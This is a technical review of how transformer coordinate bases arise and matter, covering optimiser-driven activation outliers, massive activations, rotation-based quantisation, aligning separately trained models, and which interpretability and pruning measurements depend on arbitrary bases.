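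Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD, even when the loss was the same. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach that loss, which was practical only because the model was small enough to train with Adam in less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers wrote that they had shown "conclusively" that Adam causes the outliers. Changing the optimiser clearly made the difference for this model, and comparing the models at equal loss rules out the explanation that the SGD model had learned less. But the model has only 12 million parameters, far fewer than any model in which outliers cause practical problems. Adam also differs from SGD in more than its dependence on axes, since it gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. The researchers listed how Adam causes the outliers as an open question. Their experiment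 is strong evidence that the choice of optimiser matters, but weaker evidence about which property of Adam is responsible or whether other causes matter in larger models.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, came closer to isolating that property with the OrthoAdam optimiser. It multiplies the gradient of each set of weights by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step on the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. The optimiser still has preferred axes, but they no longer coincide with the stored coordinates. They also differ between sets of weights, much as the layers' axes do in the independent-rotations model.

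They compared optimisers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. Most versions used softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | softmax-1 | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, one shared gain | softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
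| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one shared gain | softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one shared gain | softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, separate gains | softmax-1 | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 188 | 26.6 |

RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient, while SGD with momentum averages the gradient without dividing. Kurtosis is much higher with RMSProp, which suggests that the division is the main cause. OrthoAdam keeps this division and reaches nearly the same perplexity as Adam in the same number of steps, yet its kurtosis is 3.0. This suggests that the high kurtosis comes from the axes on which Adam divides, and it is better evidence than the SGD comparison because the SGD models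 trained for eight times as long as the others.

The last three rows complicate this conclusion. With separate gains, outliers return even under OrthoAdam. Gains and Adam may each be able to single out coordinates, which would be consistent with the finding that outliers can appear under Adam without gains. The row with ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Softmax acts on position space, so it can't directly favour any coordinate of the stream, and neither the shared gain nor OrthoAdam obviously favours the stored axes. Some other source of axis dependence may remain. The single kurtosis figure also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the first token.

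### Optimisers that find their own axes

Like random rotation, SOAP separates an optimiser's axes from the stored ones. It calculates a rotation from the gradients, applies Adam on the rotated axes, and rotates the result back. Rotating the residual stream also rotates the gradients and the axes SOAP calculates from them.

He et al. tested the SOAP optimizer on a 125-million-parameter pre-norm model. Their measure of kurtosis fell from 61.4 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to 5.1 with SOAP, while perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. Avoiding outliers therefore doesn't require the slow training of SGD.

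Muon instead takes the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient matrix, UΣVᵀ, and replaces the matrix with UVᵀ, which gives every singular direction the same strength. Multiplying the gradient on the left by a rotation R changes the decomposition to (RU)ΣVᵀ and the update to RUVᵀ. The update therefore rotates with the gradient, so Muon's update rule doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

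Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with two other changes. They gave each normalisation layer a single gain, and they added a trainable matrix next to the embedding matrix and another next to the unembedding matrix. They kept Adam for the embedding and unembedding matrices because Muon would have slowed training there, and they used the added matrices to spread out any outliers that Adam produced. After training, the added matrices can be merged into their neighbours.

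In models trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with ordinary Adam and 0.04 with all three changes. Four other versions that used Muon had values between about 67 and 1,575, so Muon alone was not enough. Replacing Adam in most of a model may therefore do little if other parts still favour the stored axes. Park and colleagues then used their full method to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and training took about 2% longer. They found no outliers, which extends the evidence well beyond the 12-million-parameter experiment.

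*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in activation kurtosis between models optimised with Adam and with Muon. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, including MMLU and PIQA, but higher on at least one other.

*ARO* treats SOAP and Muon as members of one family. In simplified form, each changes a weight matrix in proportion to

−R f(RᵀG),

where G is the gradient, Rᵀ rotates it to new axes, and f is a rule such as Adam's. SOAP and Muon take R from the gradient's singular directions. The ARO optimiser instead chooses R according to how f behaves, and reaches a given loss about 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW. A speed-up doesn't imply fewer outliers, though. The paper's argument for rotation is that it makes training more efficient, whereas OrthoAdam's designers chose rotation to stop activations from growing along particular coordinates.

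### How architecture and training settings contribute

He et al. argue that outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimisers like Adam. Removing the gains from the normalisation layers didn't reduce the outliers, and the model with no gains had the highest kurtosis of those they compared. They did reduce outliers with a design that removes normalisation from the stream, normalises queries and keys instead, and scales down each layer's output before adding it. At 7 billion parameters, this model's kurtosis stayed below 10, while the pre-norm model's exceeded 600 with a similar loss.

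They connect this to how similar the activation vectors for different inputs become. Let X contain n activation vectors as rows, with d coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If K is their measure of kurtosis, then

n²dK + Σ (dot products of different columns)² = Σ (dot products of rows)²,

where the right side includes the product of each row with itself. If the rows become more similar, the right side grows. Either K or the correlations between coordinates must then increase.

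For example, let both rows of X be (1, 1). All four inner products of the rows are 2, so their squares sum to 16 on the right side. On the left, the term with K = 1 contributes 8 and the correlations between the two columns contribute the other 8. After a 45-degree rotation, both rows are (√2, 0). The right side is still 16, but now K = 2 and the columns are uncorrelated. Similar inputs therefore make large outliers possible but don't determine whether the shared direction lies on an axis, which can depend on the optimiser.

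He and colleagues found this association in a 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model. The layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the activation vectors that became most alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Kurtosis and similarity rose and fell at similar times during training. This doesn't follow from the equation alone, since the correlations between columns could have increased instead.

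Training settings also affect the outliers. A smaller learning rate reduced them, sometimes without slowing training, and a larger ε in Adam reduced them in most tests. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every weight's update by almost the same number, so it behaves more like gradient descent with momentum. In the 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ brought the kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning considerably.

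Dropout can discourage outliers, even though it acts on individual axes by setting random coordinates to zero during training. When He and colleagues removed it from the 125-million-parameter model, kurtosis rose from 25.6 to 46.7. A plausible reason is that dropout can delete a feature that lies on one coordinate, but only weakens a feature spread over many.

He and colleagues also split the change in kurtosis at each training step into terms with different powers of the learning rate η. The higher-order terms caused most of the growth in kurtosis. This fits the effect of the learning rate, since halving η cuts a term in η² to a quarter. They don't have a theory that predicts when outliers will form or on which coordinates.

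### Massive activations and the first token

Some activations are far more extreme than those Dettmers and colleagues described. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports individual values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. These values were nearly the same for every text, so they acted like constant bias terms, and attention from later tokens concentrated on the positions that held them.

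Outlier coordinates and massive activations can overlap. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found coordinates whose values were large at every position and largest at the first. But what causes the large values at the first token doesn't necessarily cause the outliers at other positions.

Massive activations could help create attention sinks through normalisation. The vector (1000, 3, 4) has a root mean square of about 577, so normalisation turns it into (1.73, 0.005, 0.007). Changing the 3 and 4 to other small numbers hardly affects the result. Heads therefore read almost the same vector from a position with one huge activation, whatever its small activations are, and a head with nothing useful to copy can learn to attend there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once massive activations form, the stream vectors containing them have a stable direction across later layers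 and different texts. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B to a single coordinate, number 894 of 2,048, in the input to one MLP layer.

The attention-sink explanation requires a large vector with a fixed direction, but that direction doesn't need to be an axis. If we rotated the whole model, the heads would respond to the rotated vector exactly as before. Attention sinks could explain why a model learns a huge activation, while the optimiser or the gains explain why it occupies only one or two coordinates.

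Experiments differ on whether attention sinks need massive activations, probably because a trained model can rely on massive activations for its sinks, while a model trained differently can form sinks another way. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first MLP layer's contribution to the opening token in a trained LLaMA3 8B model eliminated both the massive activations and the sinks. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that some changes to normalisation eliminate massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. Park and colleagues also found sinks in their outlier-free models.

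Heads can rely less on the sink when they have an alternative. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that adds a trainable key and value to every head. Softmax-1 is similar, because the extra 1 in the denominator acts like a key that always scores 0 and has no value to copy. In tests by Kaul and colleagues, softmax-1 reduced how often the first token received the most attention from 53% to 2%. In a separate comparison using Adam, LayerNorm and no biases, it lowered the largest activations from 1,104 to 649, but kurtosis fell only from 264 to 245, so most of the axis alignment remained.

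### Rotating a finished model for low-precision inference

Engineers care about outliers mainly because of quantisation, which stores weights and activations with fewer bits to save memory and speed up inference. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the computer divides each value in a vector by the same step size and rounds the results to whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest absolute value in the vector determines the step size.

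For the vector (20, 1, −0.5, 0.3), the rounding step is 20/7 ≈ 2.86. The three small values round to zero, leaving (20, 0, 0, 0). A suitable rotation changes the vector to (10.4, 9.1, 10.6, 9.9), which has a step of about 1.51. Rounding these values and rotating back gives approximately (20.4, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8). The small values no longer all become zero, and the length of the error vector falls from 1.16 to 0.73. The benefit is larger in higher dimensions. With one value of 20 among 999 typical values of about 1, a random rotation reduces the step from 2.86 to around 0.6.

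Dettmers and colleagues handled outliers without rotation by keeping the outlier coordinates in 16-bit precision and using 8 bits for the other 99.9% of values. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the simplest 8-bit scheme raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while their method kept it at 12.45. However, their method needs a separate calculation for the outliers.

QuaRot instead rotates the finished model so that no outlier coordinates remain. It uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size, so each old coordinate spreads evenly over all the new ones. A later method, SpinQuant, learns its rotations. By the rotation theorem, the neighbouring weights can absorb rotations of the stream. However, He and colleagues note that both methods also apply some rotations at run time, which slows the model. For example, they rotate the neuron outputs at run time because the activation function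 prevents W_in from absorbing that rotation.

The outliers are a large component along some direction, concentrated on a few stored coordinates. Rotation spreads this component over more coordinates without removing it. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero does remove it, which is why zeroing can ruin a model that rotation leaves unharmed.

Preventing outliers during training also helps quantisation. With 4-bit weights and activations, Park and colleagues' model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Outliers remain a concern for models trained in low precision from the start. *TetraJet-v2* identifies them as one of two main obstacles to 4-bit training, and its training method includes a procedure to keep their values accurate.

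But fewer outliers don't guarantee better quantisation. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimisers and compared them at equal loss. Muon models had the smallest ratio of the largest activation to the median, and models trained with Shampoo, an optimiser related to SOAP, had the largest. After 4-bit quantisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter Muon model averaged 47.75% on three benchmarks, compared with 63.88% for the Shampoo model and 62.51% for the AdamW model. Neither the ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy across optimisers.

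He et al. had found a strong link between kurtosis and quantisation error, but they used 8 bits and varied the architecture as well as the optimiser. Vlassis et al. explain their own result by noting that an outlier measure describes rounding in one layer, while later layers can amplify or reduce the error they receive. Their result also shows that an optimiser that respects rotations can still produce large outliers. Shampoo respects rotations according to Singh's analysis, but these models had normalisation gains, which may have supplied the preferred axes.

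## Comparing and measuring models whose coordinates are arbitrary

Suppose a laboratory trains the same transformer twice from different random weights, and both versions predict text equally well. If both runs found the same solution, their weights should differ only by changes that don't affect the output. These changes are one rotation or reflection shared by the whole residual stream, an invertible linear map for each head space (a more restricted one under rotary encoding), and a reordering of the heads and neurons within each layer. Undoing them should make the two sets of weights nearly identical. Experiments on separately trained models have tested parts of this prediction.

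### Fitting a rotation between two models

Let A be a matrix whose rows are the residual stream vectors of one model for a list of tokens, and let B contain the second model's vectors for the same tokens. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection O that minimises

‖A − BO‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. O doesn't change the lengths of the rows, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the dot products between matching rows. The singular value decomposition BᵀA = UΣVᵀ gives the answer directly, O = UVᵀ.

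For example, let A have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let B have rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Then BᵀA has rows (0, −1) and (4, 0), and O has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the rows of B by O gives the rows of A, (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the two models differ only by a quarter turn.

Procrustes alignment returns an orthogonal matrix for any two sets of vectors, even unrelated ones, so the important result is how closely that matrix maps one set onto the other.

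The same method can align weights instead of activations. Token embeddings are easy to pair because both models use the same vocabulary, but neurons and heads have no shared labels. An algorithm can pair neurons by looking for the one-to-one assignment with the greatest total similarity between their weights, and pair heads by comparing W_QK and W_OV, which don't depend on the axes inside a head. The best pairing and the best rotation depend on each other, so the algorithm may have to alternate between updating the two.

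### Straight lines between two sets of weights

Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low on the straight line between their weights. The usual measure is the loss barrier, the largest value of

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

for λ between 0 and 1, where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and L is the loss.

Arbitrary coordinates alone can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. The network y = w₂w₁x computes y = x with weights (1, 1) and also with weights (−1, −1), but at their midpoint, (0, 0), it outputs zero for every input. Flipping the sign of the second network's hidden coordinate changes its weights to (1, 1), which removes the barrier.

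Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, used the freedom to choose coordinates inside heads to merge models. They rotated each head's queries and keys together, and its values and output matrix together, to bring the two models' weights as close as possible. They also reordered the neurons before merging. This matching improved the merged models on language and vision tasks, even when it covered only some of the weights. But this is only a partial test of the prediction, because the method didn't rotate the residual stream and used only rotations inside heads, whereas a head without rotary encoding allows any invertible matrix.

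Theus and colleagues did rotate the stream, using a single rotation for all layers. They trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of labelled photographs, and two 6-layer models in the style of GPT-2 on books. These are the loss barriers they found with different alignments:

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
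| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with the stream's coordinates only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with the stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned alignments start from the weight matching and adjust it to lower the loss near the middle of the line, without changing the function of either original model. The last two rows are the most direct test, because they differ only in what the alignment may do to the stream. As predicted, reordering the stream's coordinates was not enough. Part of rotation's advantage may come from easier optimisation, because a rotation of 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers that can change gradually, whereas a reordering can only change in discrete steps.

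*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (June 2026) applied a similar method to much larger models. The method combines a shared rotation and scale for the stream with invertible matrices inside heads and reorderings of heads and neurons. Each Pythia pair below has one model trained on the Pile, a text collection, and one trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates.

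| Pair of models | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after learned alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Matching the weights without using the loss barely helped, leaving a barrier of 6.04 for the Pythia-160M pair. Removing the matrices for values from the learned alignment raised the barrier from 0.18 to 0.37, while removing those for queries and keys left it at 0.18. This is consistent with Pythia's use of rotary encoding, which leaves less freedom to choose coordinates for queries and keys.

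A measured barrier also depends on how well the search for an alignment works. Transforming both models instead of one lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18, although the paper proves that this adds no new alignments. OLMo-7B's barrier of 1.53 therefore doesn't rule out a better path.

The low barriers for Pythia also need some caution, because the alignment was trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the barrier was measured on held-out articles from the same collection. The two Pythia-6.9B models had perplexities of about 13.2 and 13.0, but the mixture a tenth of the way along the line between them had a perplexity of only 9.7, and the mixture at the midpoint had 15.7. The alignment can't change the original models' functions, but it can adapt the mixtures to WikiText. The loss rises by 0.48 from the best mixture to the worst, but the reported barrier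 is only 0.18 because it compares the worst mixture with the original models.

Other abilities survived less well. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one of the Pythia-1B models scored 83.9%, the aligned mixture 64.4%, and the unaligned mixture 35.5%. So allowing for the symmetries brings separately trained models much closer together, but these results don't show that the models are the same apart from their coordinates.

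### Nine training runs of one small model

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared activations across nine public versions of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. He recorded their 512-dimensional residual streams on the same text at seven places in the network and fitted a Procrustes rotation from each of the other eight models to the first. He then tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the first model could reconstruct the activations of the others.

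Without a rotation, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the seven places. After the rotation, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean.

This is a large improvement, but reconstruction is a weak test of whether the models share features. McCann also trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of brackets. Its autoencoders explained about 98–99% of the variance of another run's activations after rotation, but they also explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore need little more than matching directions of high variance.

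Comparing when individual features are active is more informative. McCann measured how strongly each feature's activation in the first Pythia model correlated with its activation on another model's stream. The average correlation was at most 0.08 at any place before the rotation, and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15–51% of features had correlations above 0.5, depending on the place. Rotation accounts for much of the difference between the models, but many features still don't match well.

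Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model and compared their learned directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91–0.93. If one model's activations were a random rotation of another's, the feature directions should be rotated too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. Possibly the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many directions moved little during training. Comparing the directions before and after training would test this.

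McCann concludes that the best map between two runs is a rotation, but he fitted only rotations and reflections. To support this conclusion, he would also have to show that an unrestricted linear map fits no better. He also fitted a separate rotation at each place in the network, whereas an exact change of coordinates would use the same rotation everywhere. A simple test would be to compare the fitted rotations. Oskin's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would match, because aligning two models at their outputs left their intermediate concept directions nearly perpendicular.

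The weights of the bracket models didn't match either. McCann gave five of these models identical input and output matrices and searched for the best alignment of their other weights. For each pair of models, the worst-matching matrix still had a mean squared difference of 0.26–0.30, far above his threshold of 0.001. The effects of removing components from one model correlated only 0.52–0.69 with those in another, although the models behaved almost identically. Similar activations and behaviour therefore don't imply that two models compute their answers in the same way.

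### How a random rotation fits with training-made axes

McCann reports that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. This seems at first to conflict with the outlier coordinates that Adam creates, because if training favours the stored axes, one might expect two runs to agree on them.

But training can favour different axes in different runs. Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate, and the random starting weights are usually drawn the same way for each. If coordinate 5 becomes an outlier in one run, coordinate 71 can just as easily become one in another. A rotation between the models could map coordinate 5 to coordinate 71 while mixing nearly all the others at random.

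The reported statistics are not very sensitive to such a pattern. One of them is the distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2(r₁₁ + r₂₂ + … + r_dd),

where d is the number of dimensions and the r's are the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a diagonal sum near zero, so for d = 512 the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. But a matrix that merely reorders all the coordinates, leaving none in place, has a distance of exactly 32.

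The other main statistic describes the angles of R's eigenvalues, which were spread almost evenly around a circle. Permutations with long cycles also have evenly spread eigenvalues. The reported p-value of 1.000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rotation's eigenvalues repel one another and so are more evenly spaced than the independent samples the test assumes.

McCann also compared each rotation with the closest reordering of the coordinates and found a distance of 29.6, which he attributes to choosing the best match in a random matrix. At this distance, the matched entries of R average about 0.144. This is slightly too high for a random 512-dimensional rotation, where the largest entry in each row averages only about 0.134. A few coordinates that map one to one would produce this excess. A search that allowed sign flips might also produce it, since the largest entry by absolute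 value averages about 0.143. Listing the largest entries of R and checking whether they connect outlier coordinates would show which explanation is right.

Coordinates differ less between checkpoints of a single run than between seeds. McCann compared layer 3 of one Pythia-70m model at training steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found that the rotation between them was 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance for different seeds. The rotation's diagonal entries average 0.72, so the later checkpoint's axes still resemble the earlier ones. The earlier checkpoint's autoencoder nevertheless had an explained variance of −0.86 on the later activations, compared with 0.73 after rotation. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but it suggests that someone monitoring a feature during training can't assume that its direction stays fixed.

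### Neurons with fixed axes that still don't match

The axes of neuron space are privileged, but Brown and colleagues found that separately trained image networks still used them differently. When two networks shared identical, frozen early layers, their matched later neurons correlated significantly more strongly. How a network uses its later neurons therefore depends partly on what its earlier layers happened to learn.

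The same study found that linear mode connectivity improved as networks became wider, but the correlation between their neurons did not. A low barrier therefore isn't evidence that each neuron has a counterpart in the other network. When a layer has many neurons, averaging two somewhat different sets may do less damage to its total output. McCann's bracket models are consistent with this, because the largest mismatches in their weights were in the second layer's MLP.

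### What common measurements assume

Many measurements within one model also rely on its stored coordinates. The table below gives the effect of three changes that leave a model's output the same:

| Measurement | Rotation of the residual stream | Invertible change inside a head without rotary encoding | Rescaling of ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one coordinate to zero | Different effect | Different effect | Same effect |
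| Cosine similarity of two vectors | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Length of a vector | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Principal components | Rotate with the stream | Change | Change |
| L1 penalty on coordinates | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Size of the gradient for a weight matrix | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Composition score of two heads | Same | Same | Not affected |

Reordering is the only change of basis that GELU neurons allow, so all of these measurements are well defined in their neuron space. In the residual stream, rotation does not change measurements that rely only on lengths and angles. In a model with LayerNorm, the component along the all-ones vector affects cosines and lengths but has no effect on the layers, so researchers should remove it before measuring.

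The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates how much a later head reads from an earlier one. When the later head reads the information into its values, the score is

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖),

where W₁ and W₂ are the W_OV matrices of the earlier and later heads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score doesn't depend on the axes inside either head, but folding normalisation gains into W₂ changes it. Comparisons between models therefore need a consistent treatment of gains.

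A measurement can be misleading even if it doesn't depend on the basis. For example, the vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998 in every rotated basis because they share one large component, even though their remaining parts are perpendicular.

Attribution patching, another example, estimates the effect of replacing an activation as the dot product of the gradient and the change in the activation. Any invertible change of basis leaves this product the same, because the gradient transforms in the opposite way to the activation. But when McCann replaced the output of each of Pythia-70m's six layers with its mean, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The predicted increases in loss were 0.01 to 0.37 nats, whereas the actual increases were 5.1 to 6.0. The error came from the size of the change rather than the coordinates, because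 a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Averaging the gradient over 32 steps between the old and new activations raised the correlation to 0.98.

### A gradient ranking that changes while the model stays the same

Gradients with respect to weights are more sensitive to arbitrary coordinates. Suppose two heads have one-dimensional query-key spaces, and the loss depends on each head's weights w_Q and w_K only through their product. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to that product, the gradients for w_Q and w_K are g·w_K and g·w_Q. Multiplying w_Q by 4 and dividing w_K by 4 doesn't change the head's scores or the model's output. But it can change which head has the larger gradient:

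| Head | w_Q, w_K | g | Gradients for w_Q, w_K | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 2, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 2.83 |
| Second head | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Second head, rescaled | 4, ¼ | 1.5 | 0.375, 6 | 6.01 |

A program that removes the head with the smallest gradient would remove the second head before the rescaling and the first head after it.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that this problem has no limit. If an engineer multiplies one of a head's two matrices by c and divides the other by c, the squared size of its gradient takes the form

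ac² + b/c²,

where a and b are the squared gradient sizes for the two matrices before the change. This expression has a minimum of 2√(ab) but no maximum. As long as every a and b is positive, an engineer can give each head any score above its own minimum, and so put the heads in any order without changing the model's function.

To see whether this matters in practice, Kim made rescaled copies of trained models, checked that their outputs agreed, and then compared decisions based on their gradients. The main test had 66 comparisons in language classifiers, two for each of 33 attention layers. Kim rescaled the layer's queries and keys in one comparison, and its values and output matrix in the other. In the median case, the original and rescaled models shared only one of their three highest-ranked heads. The results were similar for an image transformer and for GPT-2 medium and large.

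Rescaling also affected gradient clipping, which shrinks a training example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold. Privacy-preserving training uses clipping to limit each example's influence. Rescaling changed whether the gradient was clipped for 20.8% of examples in the median test and for half of them in the worst case.

The choice of heads sometimes had a large effect on accuracy. Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from an ELECTRA model that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. The rankings from the original and rescaled weights differed on four heads. Removing the heads chosen with the original weights reduced accuracy to 50.92%, about the level of guessing, while removing those chosen with the rescaled weights reduced it only to 94.84%. So the coordinates that training happened to produce were not a better guide to importance.

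This was the largest difference among 14 such tests, and Kim chose the rescalings deliberately. In the eight public models he checked, making each pair of matrices equal in size required factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, so trained models don't seem to have large imbalances of this kind. But some compression methods rescale weights before another method ranks them, and even mild rescaling can matter. On a paraphrase-recognition task, it led to a difference of 17.89 percentage points after pruning.

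Some methods that use gradients also avoid the problem. Gradients with respect to the model's input depend only on the function the model computes. Some pruning methods multiply each weight by its gradient, and a simple rescaling leaves this product unchanged.

Kim proposes several alternatives for weight gradients:

- Remove each head in turn and measure the effect on the model's output.
- Multiply the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient. In the example, this gives 1.5 for both of the second head's weights before and after rescaling.
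- Rescale each pair of matrices to equal size before calculating gradients.

All three gave the same three highest-ranked heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. The second and third handle rescaling, but not every invertible change that a head permits. For the general case, Kim derives a score from the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices, keeping only the part that preserves the product's rank. No invertible change inside the head alters this score, but the score still uses ordinary lengths in feature space, so folding normalisation gains into the weights can change it.

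Kim notes that balancing the matrices makes the ranking consistent, so it selects the same heads in both versions, but removing those heads can still harm accuracy.

### An inner product based on the vocabulary

Instead of avoiding measurements that need lengths and angles, researchers can try to define lengths and angles that reflect what the model does. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed one such definition in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). Their causal inner product uses the rows of W_U. For two directions u and v in the space of these rows, it is

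uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows, with every vocabulary item weighted equally. If an invertible matrix changes the stream's basis, C changes to match and the inner product stays the same. Adding one vector to all rows of W_U doesn't affect C or the differences between rows.

The matching inner product for two vectors x and y in the stream is xᵀCy. W_U turns each vector into a set of logits, and xᵀCy is the covariance of the two sets across the vocabulary. For example, let the rows of W_U be (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that C has 2 and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, but their logits, (2, −2, 1, −1) and (2, −2, −1, 1), have a correlation of 0.6. The cosine under the new inner product is also 0.6, which reflects the vectors' similar effects on the output.

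The causal inner product can also turn a direction for reading a feature into one for steering it. If u is the difference between two tokens' rows of W_U, adding C⁻¹u to the final stream raises the difference between their logits. If v is the direction for a concept that varies independently of the one u represents, the logit difference for v changes by vᵀC⁻¹u, which is zero if u and v are perpendicular under this inner product.

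Park, Choe and Veitch derived the C⁻¹ inner product from the idea that concepts a speaker can vary independently, such as language and gender, should have perpendicular directions. Among the 27 concepts they tested in LLaMA-2 7B, unrelated ones were mostly close to perpendicular under this inner product. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in that model, though less consistently. But near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too.

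The derivation is partly arbitrary. It assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, counting a rare word fragment as much as "the". This assumption still allows a family of inner products, and the derivation uses the simplest. More importantly, W_U describes how the model reads the stream at the end. A direction in an early layer may affect the output mainly through attention or neurons, which C doesn't account for.

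### A basis built from the next layer

The Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the layers themselves to choose axes. The method has three main steps:

1. It removes directions along which the activations hardly vary and rescales the rest to have equal variance. Any two starting bases now differ only by a rotation.
2. It calculates how small changes in one layer affect the next, and chooses axes along which these effects separate as far as possible, using a singular value decomposition.
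3. It scales each axis by its importance for later computation, so that directions with no effect shrink to zero.

Principal components depend only on how much activations vary, so a direction that later layers don't use can still rank high among them. The Local Interaction Basis removes such directions. On a small network trained on modular addition and another trained on CIFAR-10, its features mattered more to the computation and had fewer interactions with one another than principal components did.

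In language models, it didn't make the features substantially more interpretable or their interactions substantially sparser. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models. One likely obstacle is superposition, which no choice of axes can remove. Averaging the effects of small changes over many texts may also hide features that matter only in particular contexts.
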